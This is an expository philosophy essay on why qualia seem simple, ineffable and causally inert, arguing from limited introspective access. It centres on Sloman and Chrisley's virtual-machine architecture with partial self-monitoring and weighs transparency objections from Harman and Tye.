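# Access to Perceptual States Without Access to Their Mechanisms: Why Experience Can Look Simple and Causally Inert

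## The puzzle about experience and the proposed explanation

Philosophers of mind use the word *qualia* for the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a toothache hurts. To many people who reflect on them, qualia seem simple, impossible to describe to anyone who has not had them, accessible to only one person, and cut off from the physical causes at work everywhere else in the body. Some philosophers conclude that qualia cannot be physical. Others suspect that qualia seem strange because of how people learn about their own minds. On their account, a perceiver can inspect some of the states its senses produce, but not how those states come about, what physically makes them up, or what they do. Aaron Sloman, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, and Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, gave the most explicit version of this explanation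 in 2003.

### Feeling and function

Someone looks at a ripe tomato. She tells it apart from the green ones beside it, remembers that it was paler yesterday, and says that it is ready to eat. To explain these abilities, a scientist would look for mechanisms in the eye and brain that do the sorting, remembering or talking. The red also looks a certain way to her while she does all this. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers treated the abilities and the look as separate problems. Explaining how a system discriminates stimuli, reports its states or directs its attention is an "easy" problem, though Chalmers expected the details to take a century or two to work out. Explaining why any felt quality accompanies this activity is the *hard problem*.

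A comparison with genes shows why Chalmers separates explaining a function from explaining experience. Once biologists have shown how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, it makes no sense to object that they have not explained how DNA comes to be a gene, because being a gene just means storing and passing on that information. A similar objection does seem reasonable for the tomato, because a complete account of how the woman sorts, remembers and reports colours seems to leave open why the tomato looks like that to her, or looks like anything. Chalmers allows that experience may turn out to have a function, but claims that describing the function would not, on its own, explain the experience.

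Joseph Levine had already named this difficulty the *explanatory gap* in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). Levine compared the statement "Pain is the firing of C-fibers" (C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry pain signals) with "Heat is the motion of molecules". The two statements have the same form, but someone who understands molecular motion can see why it should melt butter, whereas nothing about the firing of a nerve fibre explains why it should feel like pain rather than like something else. This gap in explanation does not by itself show that pain is distinct from the firing of C-fibres.

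The word "consciousness" covers both sides of this divide, so *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) distinguishes two kinds. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it. Block offers no non-circular definition and thinks one can only point to examples, such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. A state is *access-conscious* if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational guidance of speech and action. The woman's view of the tomato is conscious in both senses. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex have *blindsight*. When shown a line in the blind part of the visual field, they report seeing nothing, yet when pressed to guess whether it is vertical or horizontal, they often guess correctly. Block thinks they lack both kinds of consciousness of the line, since the information never becomes available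 for reasoning, though blindsight is sometimes cited as a case of access without phenomenal consciousness. The condition does show that information from the senses can influence a person's answers without the person knowing they have it.

*Introspection* is whatever process gives a system information about its own current mental states. The process need not resemble an inner eye or be accurate. A *representation* is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as information about that thing, though it may be inaccurate. *Realisation* is the relation between a higher-level state and the lower-level states that constitute it on a given occasion. Some pattern of activity in the woman's neurons realises her seeing red at this moment, much as a pattern of voltages in a chip realises a running word processor.

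### The traditional marks of qualia

The usual list of what is special about qualia comes from an opponent of them. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, introduces the notion by example (the way a glass of milk looks to you at sunset) and then draws from the tradition four properties that qualia are supposed to have, in order to argue that nothing in experience has them. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Architectural Requirements for Consciousness*, restate the four as beliefs that an agent is prone to hold about its own states, which makes them easier to work with:

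- *Ineffability*: the agent believes that it cannot completely communicate these aspects of its state to anyone else.
- *Intrinsicness*: it believes that the state has these aspects in itself, and not because of, say, the job the state does in the agent's mind.
- *Privacy*: it believes that only it could have this kind of knowledge of them.
- *Immediacy*: it believes that it knows them directly, without further evidence.

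Two more appearances belong with these. One is simplicity, which Dennett treats as part of the traditional idea of an intrinsic property. The quality seems atomic, with no parts for a speaker to describe. Simplicity is listed separately here because a property can be both intrinsic and complicated, like the shape of a pebble.

Experience can also look causally inert, or *epiphenomenal*, meaning that physical events cause it but it has no effects of its own. Dennett imagines a wine-tasting machine that takes a sample and prints a chemical assay and some commentary about a velvety Pinot, perhaps more accurately and consistently than human tasters could. Most people still feel that the machine lacks something they have when they taste wine. But if the machine can do everything the tasters do, whatever else the tasters have seems to do nothing. This inference is weaker than it feels. Block compares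 phenomenal consciousness to the water in a hydraulic computer. An electrical computer could run the same computation without water, but that wouldn't mean the water in the hydraulic computer does nothing.

Whether experience really has these features matters because many philosophers have used them to argue against *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. A description of those relations would leave out any intrinsic quality. If experience lacks these features, a functionalist has to explain why it seems to have them. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia*, take their description of that task from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who asks a theory of phenomenal consciousness to explain five things. The first is how conscious states come to have any feel at all. The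 other four are why the properties of experience *seem* intrinsic, ineffable and private, and why we *seem* to know them infallibly. An argument about limited introspection directly addresses these four, but whether it also helps explain the feel is a much harder question.

### The argument step by step

Steps 1 to 4 are premises, and the last two follow from them if the argument works.

1. In perceiving, an agent builds intermediate representations: states that lie between the sensory input and the final recognition of an object.
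2. Introspection gives the agent access to some of these representations.
3. Introspection does not give the agent access to their mechanisms.
4. The agent forms its judgements about its experience from what introspection makes available, and it tends to take what introspection does not show as absent.
5. So the agent would judge its experience to be simple, indescribable, private and causally inert, even if it were none of these.
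6. So the fact that an agent makes these judgements is weak evidence that its experience has these features.

Premise 1 is widely accepted in perceptual psychology, and speech illustrates it well. To understand a spoken sentence, a listener has to process it as sound, phonemes, words, grammar and meaning. Chrisley and Sloman point out that every normal speaker uses all these levels, but only expert linguists are, or can easily become, aware of all of them. The example therefore also lends some support to premises 2 and 3. It also suggests that training in linguistics or at art school may give people access to states they had used for years without being aware of them.

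In vision, the evidence for premise 2 comes from small experiments that anyone can do. If the woman gently wiggles her lower eyelid with a finger, she becomes aware of motion but does not think the tomato is moving. Chrisley and Sloman infer that she has noticed something about her own seeing. Gilbert Harman and others disagree because they think introspection reveals only features of the thing seen.

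As for premise 3, Chrisley and Sloman mention sensory details that the system constantly overwrites, and feature-detectors in fast control loops whose intermediate states leave no record for later inspection. A system cannot detect changes in states that it cannot consult. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, named for the problem of explaining why people find consciousness hard to explain, Chalmers imagines a computer system that can report on its own representations. If asked why it says that a green object is present, the system can answer that it is representing one. If then asked why it says that it is representing one, it may have nothing to add, because its designers gave it no access to whatever put it in that state.

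The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The classic illustration is a stage trick that David Armstrong used in 1968, in which a cloth covers a woman's head and she looks headless because the audience does not see a head. Armstrong thought that people make a similar mistake about their minds. Introspection does not reveal that consciousness is a process in the brain, and they take it to have revealed that consciousness is something else. Chalmers objects that this step is far from automatic. When a tall stranger blocks your view of somebody's head, that person does not look headless. Most people have no idea how the processes on their computers are implemented, yet those processes do not strike them as non-physical. Introspecting a belief about the capital of France does not reveal neurons either, but the belief does not seem very mysterious. Premise 4 therefore needs an explanation of why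 people are tempted to go from "not shown" to "absent" for the look of red, and much less so for a belief about France.

Chrisley and Sloman suggest that an agent with limited resources cannot go on justifying its judgements forever, so it needs a stopping point that does not invite another question. Treating some of its own states as known without evidence provides one. This gives the agent a reason to believe that it knows these states immediately. It also gives the agent a reason to believe that their features are intrinsic, because it would need further evidence to establish any feature that depended on a state's relations with other things. The suggestion is a sketch of a design, and nobody has shown that human beings work this way. But it does not depend on mistaking a hidden thing for a missing one, so it could hold even if Armstrong's analogy fails.

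Step 5 is conditional, and easy to overread. It leaves open whether experience is simple, private and the rest. Chrisley and Sloman themselves think that ineffability is in a sense real, although they hold that an agent can be disposed to believe all four of Dennett's properties when some or all of them are false. Step 6 then uses an ordinary point about evidence. Let F be the claim that an experience is simple and J the fact that its subject judges it simple. By Bayes' theorem,

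P(F | J) / P(not-F | J) = [P(F) / P(not-F)] × [P(J | F) / P(J | not-F)].

The second factor on the right measures how much the judgement should change the odds that experience is simple. Suppose, for illustration, that agents with simple experiences judge them simple 99 per cent of the time. If agents with complex experiences made the same judgement only 10 per cent of the time, the odds on simplicity would rise almost tenfold. If poor introspective access led them to make it 90 per cent of the time, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.1. The argument must therefore show that limited access makes the judgement likely, not just possible, in an agent whose experience is complex. How likely it is depends on the strength of the tendency in premise 4. Any other grounds for thinking experience simple or non-physical are unaffected.

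### Three kinds of hidden mechanism

"Mechanism" in premise 3 could mean the processing that produces a representation, the physical states that realise it, or the causal links through which it acts. Introspection may miss all three, but each omission explains a different aspect of how experience seems.

Simplicity is the feature that the hidden processing explains best. Before the tomato looks red, the woman's visual system has compared signals from several kinds of receptor and adjusted for the light in the kitchen. If she can introspect the result but not the comparisons, the red will seem to have no parts. It will also seem independent of its surroundings. Chrisley and Sloman remark that colour appears non-relational, although various illusions show that the processing behind it is highly relational.

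The hidden realisation of experience bears on the explanatory gap. The woman cannot tell from the look of red that neurons realise it, or that silicon does not, and she could remain ignorant of this even with complete access to the processing. Software engineers are used to the distinction between processing and its physical realisation. As Chrisley and Sloman note, the tools that make a program's normally inaccessible states detectable during debugging are very different from those that detect physical and chemical states. A perceiver with the equivalent of a good debugger might stop calling red simple but still be baffled that it could be anything in a brain.

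Experience can look causally inert only if its effects are hidden from introspection. The woman's experience of red draws her attention, leaves a memory and leads her to reach for one tomato rather than another, but introspection may show her the red without showing her these connections. People can certainly fail to notice the effects of a perceptual state. Block describes a task in which participants count the vowels in a list of words and afterwards neither recall nor recognise the words, yet are more likely to complete "rea-" as "reason" if "reason" was on the list. This is only indirect evidence that *conscious* states have hidden effects, since the participants could not recall the words either. People also attribute many effects to their experiences in everyday life. Someone who snatches her hand from a stove will say she did so because it hurt.

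## How a system can inspect its perceptual states but not what produces them

In *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), Sloman and Chrisley describe an *architecture*, a plan of a mind's main components and the connections between them, for a mind that can examine some of its own perceptual states but not how those states arise. They also give reasons why evolution or an engineer might produce such a mind. If they are right, premises 2 and 3 of the argument would probably hold for any agent with rich senses, limited resources and some use for monitoring itself, not only for humans.

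### Virtual machines

Suppose someone keeps her household budget in a spreadsheet. When she raises the figure for rent, the total rises too. The higher rent is a good causal explanation for the higher total, and if the total looked wrong, she would check the formula before the hardware. Yet if she opened up the computer, she would find no cells, formulas or rent, only circuits changing voltage. The computer may even move the column to a different part of its memory while she works, without changing the budget.

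A *virtual machine*, in Sloman and Chrisley's sense, is a running system like this one, described by its information-processing states rather than the physical parts that implement it. An unused copy of the spreadsheet program on a disk does not count, because it is not running. Sloman warns in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* that virtual machines have nothing to do with virtual reality. Sloman and Chrisley think that a mind is a virtual machine, or a collection of them, running on a brain.

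This is a version of functionalism. In simple versions, a mind is in one total state at a time, like a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. In Sloman and Chrisley's *virtual machine functionalism*, many states can exist at once, begin and end at different times, and affect one another. Some of them may never affect outward behaviour.

The spreadsheet shows how a system could have access to its states without access to how they are realised. A formula can refer to any cell in the budget, but no formula returns the voltage in a memory chip. The program can examine its own contents only in the terms that the virtual machine provides. If introspection is a process inside a virtual machine, then a person could use it to learn a great deal about her own percepts without learning anything about her neurons. Conversely, Sloman (1978) remarks in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* that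 nobody will find out much about how a complex operating system works by examining the innards of the computer.

Hidden processing needs a different explanation from hidden hardware, because the steps that produce a percept belong to the same virtual machine as the percept. A spreadsheet, for example, can display its formulas as easily as their results. To explain why a mind would have access only to the results, Sloman and Chrisley need to say more about how its parts fit together.

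### Three layers and several levels of perception

Their design has three layers, which evolved at different times and all operate at once. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee across a crowded room uses all three.

- The *reactive* layer detects conditions and responds to them. It keeps the cup level when somebody brushes against her arm. Reactive mechanisms can learn, steer round obstacles and settle conflicts between responses such as fighting and fleeing, but they cannot represent situations that the senses have not detected.
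- The *deliberative* layer builds descriptions of possible actions or explanations, compares them and chooses between them. It lets her work out that the route past the window is longer but safer.
- The *meta-management* layer monitors, evaluates and partly controls the other two. It lets her realise that she has been staring at the coffee and not looking where she is going, and shift her attention.

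The term "meta-management" comes from Luc Beaudoin's work in 1994. It stresses control because a system that only recorded its own activities would get little benefit from the records. Sloman's examples of control include speeding up a monitored process, slowing it down, suspending it, abandoning it or changing its priority. The full human-like version of the design, called H-CogAff, was still a sketch in 2010, and Sloman's group had implemented only parts of it.

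Perception in this design works at several levels of abstraction at the same time, and different parts of the system use the results for different purposes. Sloman calls this "multi-window" perception, in contrast to the "peephole" perception in many diagrams of artificial minds, where a component at the edge sends one finished description inwards. While the woman carries her coffee, visual information helps her keep her balance, guide her hand, plan around the chairs and see that a friend at the table looks worried. Sloman first assumed that all visual processing contributed to the single task of describing the environment, but later called this a mistake.

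Popeye, a program that Sloman and colleagues wrote at Sussex in the 1970s, shows what the levels might be. It interpreted artificial pictures of jumbled letters by grouping dots into lines, lines into overlapping flat bars, bars into letters and letters into a word. It did not have to finish one level before starting the next, and it could use a partial guess at the word to recheck an ambiguous patch of the picture. Every level had its own representations, so Popeye satisfied premise 1, though it did not raise philosophical questions about its own perception. It handled only straight-edged shapes in black and white, with no movement or solid objects, and we can learn little from its success about how human vision works in detail.

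### Links to the monitoring layer

A machine could have all these levels of perception with little or no real introspection. Its visual system might build an elaborate series of descriptions and pass on only the last, such as "a table, two metres ahead". To examine how the table *looks*, the machine also needs connections from the intermediate descriptions to the meta-management layer. Sloman and Chrisley's account of qualia depends on these connections, which carry the contents of some intermediate states but need not carry any information about the operations that produced those contents.

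Nearly every program has access to its own states in a trivial sense, since even checking whether two stored numbers are equal involves reading its own contents. Sloman therefore counts introspection as non-trivial only if part of the system observes other parts while they are running, describes them at a fairly high level and keeps the descriptions for later use. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting and uses the result to trigger the heating, but it keeps no record of the comparison. A person who notices that a problem has begun to feel hopeless must have some record of how her earlier attempts went.

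She also needs to represent her own states *as* representations. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives the example of a man who believes there are fairies in his garden. To understand him, a neighbour must represent his belief without believing in the fairies herself. Sloman suggests that a system could store such information in an "encapsulated" form that prevents its normal uses. Encapsulation would also help a system think about appearances. For example, the system could record that a coin looks oval from this angle without preparing its hand to pick up something oval.

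The machinery for inspecting perceptual states uses resources, so it needs to be useful. Drawing is one skill that seems to depend on it. Beginners tend to draw a table in the shape they know it has, and the picture comes out wrong. They improve when they learn to attend to the outline the table presents from where they are sitting and compare it with the outline on the paper. Similarly, a patient having an eye test has to report whether the letters look sharper through one lens or another, not just which letters are on the chart.

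Sloman gives the example of people learning an instrument, who often find it hard to keep listening to important aspects of their own playing, although they have no trouble listening to somebody else's. They have to learn to monitor something that was already available to them.

Self-monitoring also makes errors easier to correct. Sloman points out that a single control mechanism for every possible situation would be very complicated. A simpler design is often to have several mechanisms, each suited to one kind of situation, and another that monitors them, switches between them and modifies the ones that go wrong. A driver in fog who realises that she is judging distance by how faint things look can slow down and stop relying on that cue. Without access to how things look, she could learn that she had misjudged the distance but not what had misled her.

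These benefits make it plausible that some creatures would have such links, but they don't prove that evolution selected for them in our ancestors. Drawing in perspective is much too recent to have driven that selection. At most it shows that the links exist in adults, or that practice can create or extend them. Sloman accepts that practice could do this, and mentions artistic training and biofeedback as ways a system might come to monitor more of itself.

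### The table

Sloman and Chrisley's main example is a table. As someone walks round it, she sees a solid object whose shape stays the same. She can also attend to how it looks, which changes with every step.

Suppose the table top is a square with sides one metre long, and she is facing one edge. The width of an edge in the image is proportional to its real width divided by its distance in front of her. If the near edge is one metre away and the far edge two, the near edge is twice as wide in the image as the far one, and the outline is a trapezium. If she steps back one metre, the distances become two metres and three, and the near edge is only one and a half times as wide. If she moves round to a corner, the outline is no longer a trapezium, although the table top is still square.

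She can use the three-dimensional description to judge whether the table will go through the door. The answer doesn't depend on where she is standing, so the description should stay the same when she moves. Her visual system uses the two-dimensional outline as an intermediate state in working out the solid shape. She usually has no reason to think about the outline, but she can attend to it if her meta-management layer has a link to that state.

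She has found something with four sides and unequal angles that has been changing shape. Nothing in the room fits that description, since the table has not changed. The thing disappears when she shuts her eyes, though the table presumably does not, and a friend on the other side of the table would describe a different outline. She would naturally conclude that she has discovered another kind of object, which exists in her and which only she can observe. Philosophers have given such objects names like "sense data" and "qualia".

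On Sloman and Chrisley's account, she is partly right. A state of a virtual machine in her does change as she walks, and her self-monitoring has put her in touch with it. She is wrong if she supposes that this state must itself be shaped like a trapezium. A state can represent four sides without having any, just as a cell in the household budget can contain the number 900 without being 900 of anything. If she also tries to find out how the outline came about, she finds nothing, because the links give her access to the outline but not to the operations that detected its edges or used them to work out the solid shape. She could easily conclude that there were no such operations.

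The example assumes that she is attending to her own state rather than to a fact about the table, such as its orientation towards her. Harman and others would dispute that. The design shows how attention to an inner state is possible, but it cannot establish whether people attend to one when they think about how a table looks.

### Qualia as objects of self-observation

Sloman and Chrisley use this account to define qualia as the objects of internal self-observation, the states that an agent picks out when it attends to how things appear to it. The definition is architecture-based because it relies on a theory of the agent's design. The agent needs no such theory to form its own concepts of its qualia, since it forms them by sorting the states it observes. Chrisley and Sloman later called their position "revisionism about qualia", because it keeps qualia but gives up some of what philosophers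 have said about them.

The definition makes it easy to show that qualia exist. Any agent that observes its own perceptual states has them, and they have causes and effects like other states of a virtual machine. Sloman and Chrisley also rely on the definition when they reply to philosophers who imagine zombies, creatures just like us but without experience. But many people will not recognise it as a description of what they mean by qualia. An insect with good eyes and no meta-management layer would have perceptual states but no qualia, so by definition nothing would look any way to it. Someone who thinks a bee might have experiences without ever observing them will say that this is a definition of something other than experience.

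Background noise raises a similar difficulty. Sloman observes that people may become aware of a humming sound only because somebody mentions it or because it stops. Whether the hum had a felt quality before that depends on how qualia are defined. It did not if qualia are only the states an agent is actually observing, but it did if they include every state the agent could observe, in which case a quale can go unnoticed. Both definitions are consistent with the design, but the choice matters to philosophers who hold that we know our qualia simply by having them.

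Such philosophers often add that people cannot be wrong about how things seem to them. Sloman regards introspection as a kind of perception, liable to error like any other. A voltmeter cannot be wrong about what voltage it reports, he says, but it can easily be wrong about the voltage. Similarly, a person cannot be wrong about what seems to her to be going on inside her, though she may be wrong about what is actually going on. The comparison works well for claims about processing but is less convincing for pain, because many people would deny that there is any further fact, corresponding to the voltage, that someone in agony could be wrong about.

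### Why the monitoring has to be partial

This design allows a system to inspect the results of its processing without inspecting the processing itself. It does not yet explain why a system would be built this way, since a designer could connect everything to the monitoring layer.

Sloman, following a 1968 argument by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, replies that this would lead to an infinite regress. Monitoring is itself a process, so a system that must monitor every process must also monitor its monitoring, and so on. Suppose that a task takes a million steps and that recording each step takes one more. Recording the task then takes another million steps, recording those takes a million more, and the system never catches up. But if each step of monitoring summarises ten steps at the level below, the extra work is a tenth of a million steps, plus a hundredth, plus a thousandth and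 so on, which comes to about 11 per cent of the original task. A finite system therefore cannot keep a complete record of its processes, but it can monitor all of them, including the monitoring itself, through summaries. Such summaries tend to leave out the details of how each result was produced.

Monitors can also watch one another instead of forming a hierarchy. Catriona Kennedy, a doctoral student in Sloman's group, designed a software protection system in which several monitors watched both the main program and one another. After training, each could detect and repair abnormal behaviour in any of the others. But even these monitors looked for anomalies rather than keeping a full history of what every part had done.

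Most of the other reasons for partial monitoring come from practical computing. Sloman compiled a list of them in 1978, for readers "not familiar with programming", and several apply directly to perception:

- *Cost.* Explicit records take up storage and processing time. A program called Hacker, which Gerald Sussman wrote in the 1970s, kept records that helped it to learn from its mistakes, but only when it ran in a special "careful mode".
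- *Private workspace.* A subsystem may do its work in a store that nothing else can consult. If its mechanisms are hard-wired, it may be impossible to change them so that they put the information elsewhere.
- *Overwriting.* A temporary store may hold information that is as accessible as any other for a moment, until the system uses the space again. A search that begins after that will always come too late.
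- *Interference.* An operating system manages the traffic between a computer's programs and devices. If it has to print out details of how it is doing so, the printing adds to the traffic and alters what it is reporting.

Fast control loops combine several of these problems. When the woman reaches for her cup, her nervous system repeatedly compares the position of her hand with the position of the cup and corrects the difference. Each comparison is useful only until the next one replaces it. Storing them all would take a lot of resources and might slow the movement, and she would have no obvious use for them.

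Other items on the list concern information that the system holds but cannot yet use. It may never have indexed a record, or may look for it in the wrong place. It may have reached a conclusion too soon and stopped examining the evidence. It may also lack a concept. For example, someone who has never grasped what symmetry is cannot be conscious of the symmetry in a pattern. Learning can remove these obstacles, but practice cannot recover data that the system has destroyed. If human perception works in roughly this way, training should give people access to some intermediate states and leave others permanently inaccessible.

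Information that a person cannot access may still be available to parts of her. In *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Dennett distinguishes a person's access to information from *computational access*, the kind that one part of a program has to information in another. The process that works out the table's solid shape must have access to data about edges, but that doesn't mean the woman does.

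In the 1978 book, Sloman argued that mental processes can stay out of consciousness just because the system lacks a mechanism for reporting them, so we needn't postulate another mechanism that keeps them out. This reverses the usual puzzle, because the hard thing to explain is how anything becomes accessible at all. He also allowed for deliberate suppression of the kind Freud described, but the argument about perception doesn't depend on it.

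### The iceberg conjecture

Sloman and Chrisley suggest that consciousness is like the tip of an iceberg. The states that people can notice in themselves depend on a much larger amount of information-processing that they cannot notice. The strong form of their conjecture is that consciousness as we know it could not exist without this unconscious processing. Sloman and Chrisley admit that they have not proved this.

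The arguments about resources and regress do not prove it either. They show that a finite system cannot keep a complete record of itself, but not how much it must leave out. A very simple system might record most of what it did. The arguments also do not rule out creatures with experiences like ours and far less unconscious processing. To rule them out, we would need to know exactly which unconscious processes each conscious state depends on.

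No fixed class of processes has to stay unconscious. Changing gear takes all of a learner's attention, but an experienced driver does it without noticing. Sloman infers that conscious and unconscious processes can have the same content but differ in whether the information is available to the processes that make decisions for the whole system.

The argument about qualia requires only the weaker claim that human self-monitoring in fact leaves out most of the processing behind perception, which the example of speech makes very plausible. Sloman compares the results of introspection with the ancient theory of earth, air, fire and water. Our ancestors' senses were good enough for everyday life but gave them a poor idea of what matter is. Introspection may likewise be adequate for controlling our thoughts but a poor guide to their nature.

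### Can anyone test the proposal?

One objection is that the proposal cannot be falsified, because it includes a general scheme that almost any mind would fit and postulates inner states that may have no outward signs. Sloman and Chrisley reply that the demand for falsifiability misunderstands their aim, which is to explain how something is *possible*, in this case how a mechanism could have states that it would describe as philosophers describe qualia. Such an explanation does not predict that the thing will happen on a given occasion, so a failed prediction cannot refute it.

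The reply goes back to Sloman's 1978 book, which argued that explaining possibilities is a central part of science, even when the explanations are not falsifiable. Two reviewers, Hofstadter (1980) and the philosopher Stephen Stich, criticised the chapter containing this claim, but Sloman has continued to defend the claim. In the book's example, a computer vision program may explain how it is possible to interpret an untidy image, yet fail to predict what a person will notice in it, since that depends on her interests, hopes and fears as well as her ability to see. The program can still gain some support if it makes the same mistakes people make.

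The reply works for the general scheme. Building a mechanism that came to talk about private inner objects would show that one is possible, whatever human beings are like. But the argument about qualia also depends on human beings being mechanisms of this kind, which is an empirical claim. Evidence that people could report the steps behind a percept as readily as the result would count against it.

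Sloman has also proposed a test for working models. A single design, with no feature added just to pass the test, should be able to produce one robot that becomes convinced it has qualia and another that studies the same question and decides that talk of qualia is nonsense. In 2010 he judged that no design yet proposed came close to passing. Even a design that passed would not show that people reach their opinions about qualia in the same way.

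## Does introspection reach inner states or only the world?

Sloman and Chrisley's design would let a mind attend to its own perceptual states, but many philosophers doubt that people ever do this. On their view, someone who thinks about how a table looks is still thinking about the table. According to Premise 2, people have access to some of the representations in their own perceptual systems. If these philosophers are right, that premise is false or at least badly worded.

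### Eloise and the tree

The best-known version of this doubt comes from Harman (1990), whose paper *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience* defends functionalism against the familiar objection that it leaves out the intrinsic qualities of experience. According to this objection, anyone who attends to a pain in her leg, or to how a red apple looks to her, is aware of such a quality.

In reply, Harman separates the features that give an experience its content from the features that a person becomes aware of by having the experience. The pattern of the paint makes a painting a painting of a unicorn, and a viewer can turn her attention from the unicorn to the paint. When she looks at a real tree, something about her experience likewise makes it an experience of a tree, but Harman thinks she is not aware of this "mental paint". The colours she sees all seem to her to belong to the tree and its surroundings.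 He predicts that readers who look at a tree and try to attend to their experience will find only features of the tree, including relational ones such as how it is placed "from here". If he is right, functionalism may leave out the intrinsic features of experience, but it does not leave out anything we are aware of.

Philosophers call experience *transparent* because we seem to look straight through it. In *The puzzle of transparency*, Tye (2015) finds it easy to switch his attention from an apple to a banana beside it. But when he tries to switch from the apple to his experience of the apple, nothing changes, except perhaps that he notices something new about the apple.

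*Translucent experiences* (Smith 2007) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. The weaker version, that you cannot attend to how a cat looks without attending to the cat, is fairly uncontroversial. Harman and Tye make the much stronger claim that there is nothing else to attend to. Only the stronger claim threatens premise 2, because under the weaker one Eloise could still be aware of the tree and of something about her experience at the same time.

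Eloise's failure to find any mental paint is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. Demircioglu (2020), in *Harman on Mental Paint and the Transparency of Experience*, objects that she might be aware of the paint without being able to tell it apart from the features of the tree. Smith similarly argues that if sense data exist, people could be aware of them all the time and mistake them for physical objects. Eloise's report therefore doesn't refute the view that there are inner objects, though anyone who holds that view has to explain why those objects seem to be out in the world.

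Harman's argument even gives some support to premise 3. If the mental paint is a pattern of activity in Eloise's brain, premise 3 predicts that she will not find it through introspection. Harman and defenders of the argument about qualia can agree that introspection does not reach the physical basis of an experience, but they disagree about whether it reaches the experience at all.

### An experience of an experience

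Chrisley and Sloman tried Harman's exercise and reported a different result. When they attend to their seeing, they sometimes notice what they call features of the mode of perception. For example, a computer screen shows more legible detail near the point where the eyes are fixed, and this region moves when the eyes move, but nobody thinks a sharp patch is sliding across the screen itself. In their other example, the eyelid experiment described earlier, Eloise becomes aware of motion but does not experience it as a feature of the tree. Chrisley and Sloman add that our sensorimotor systems are good at telling changes in the world from changes in the perceiver, so it would not be surprising if the difference sometimes showed up in experience.

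Their reply belongs to an old tradition. Locke wrote in 1690 that the mind's perception of its own operations was enough like the senses to be called "internal Sense", and David Armstrong defended a similar view in the 1960s. An obvious objection is that we have no organ for introspection. Kriegel concedes this in *A New Perceptual Theory of Introspection*, while defending a version of the inner-sense view. Kriegel claims only that introspection resembles perception in how it presents its objects, and doubts that philosophers can show by reasoning alone that the two do the same job in the same way. In Sloman and Chrisley's design, the links from perceptual states to the meta-management layer do what an organ would do.

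In Chrisley and Sloman's 2016 model, when Eloise introspects on her visual experience of a tree, she has a second experience whose object is the first. The second experience represents the first as having certain features. Harman may then be right that the first experience makes her aware of the tree and its colours but not of these features. She becomes aware of them by having the second experience. Chrisley and Sloman add that these might be the features that give the first experience its content, which would make them a kind of mental paint.

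That addition is compatible with premise 3 if f belongs to the level of the virtual machine, even though whatever makes E an experience of a tree sounds like part of the mechanism. In the household spreadsheet, the rent cell represents a particular rent because it contains a particular number. A formula can read that number but not the voltages that realise it. Similarly, N could register how E represents the tree without registering anything about neurons.

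Mandik (2006), in *The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such*, uses a thermometer to show how one state can carry information about both the world and itself. The column of mercury indicates the temperature of the room and also its own height, and replacing the scale in degrees with one in millimetres makes the instrument "introspective". Mandik adapts this analogy from the philosopher Paul Churchland to argue that strong transparency is implausible, because it would mean that people could never learn to read their sensations as information about the sensations themselves. Mandik also suggests that transparency seems so natural because children learn to call objects red or blue long before they learn, if they ever do, that there are sensations of red and blue.

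The analogy makes it plausible that people *could* read their own states, but it cannot show that Eloise does so when she thinks about how the tree looks. Churchland drew the bolder conclusion that someone who knew enough neuroscience could introspect brain states as brain states. If Eloise had learned which area of the cortex is active when people see motion, she might come to think of activity in that area automatically whenever she saw something move. This would not weaken premise 3 much, because she would be applying a theory learned from other people's experiments. Without that theory, she could learn nothing about her cortex from seeing motion.

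### Can the two experiences occur together?

The N and E model has a timing problem. If Eloise can have only one experience at a time, E is over once N begins, so N cannot be an experience of E. At best, N could be an experience of a memory of E.

One answer is that a perceiver and the thing perceived need not exist at the same time. We naturally say that someone sees a distant star, not a memory or representation of it, even if the star stopped existing before she was born. N could be related in the same way to an experience that had just ended. The delay could allow errors, but Chrisley and Sloman already accept that introspection makes mistakes.

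They can also deny that Eloise has only one experience at a time. She may have several at once, or E may be part of N. This answer suits their theory best, because a virtual machine can be in many states at once, some nested inside others. For example, a computer can run a spreadsheet and a program that monitors it at the same time.

Their remaining answer allows N to provide information about E even when E is not occurring. A computer that is not running Firefox still has Firefox's code on its disk, and that code helps determine the computer's state once someone opens the program. Someone could learn about that state in advance by inspecting the code. Likewise, N might depend on the stored structures that determine what E is like, and might reveal features that E shares with them. I find this the least attractive answer for the argument about qualia, because learning what an experience would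 be like is an odd way to notice one, and because the answer brings introspection close to the machinery that is hidden according to premise 3.

The argument doesn't depend much on which answer is best. Even if all of them failed, Eloise would still remember E from a moment ago, and the argument would work just as well if that memory preserved what E represented but not how E came about.

### Blur and point of view

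A defender of transparency can reply that the supposed features of experience are really relations between the object and the viewer. Harman's phrase "from here" already allows for this. A tree that partly hides a house from where Eloise is standing would do so even if nobody stood there. Smith, who rejects transparency, agrees that such facts pose no problem for it. The changing outline of Sloman and Chrisley's table is the same sort of fact, since a camera in the same place would record the same outline. The viewer's visual system may well compute that outline as an intermediate state, but when she notices the outline, she may only be noticing how the table is placed relative to her.

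Which part of the screen looks sharp to Eloise depends on her eyes as well as on the screen. The defender can again reply that she is aware of many details near the point where she is looking and few elsewhere. This is a difference in how much of the screen she is aware of, and it need not involve awareness of anything else.

In the eyelid case, the tree may look as if it is moving even though she doesn't believe it is. Visual illusions often persist when people know better. Paul Boghossian and David Velleman, whom Demircioglu quotes, describe a case that is harder to explain this way. If you press the side of one eyeball while reading, you can see a line of type twice, but you do not see the page as having two identical lines, and you cannot make yourself see it that way.

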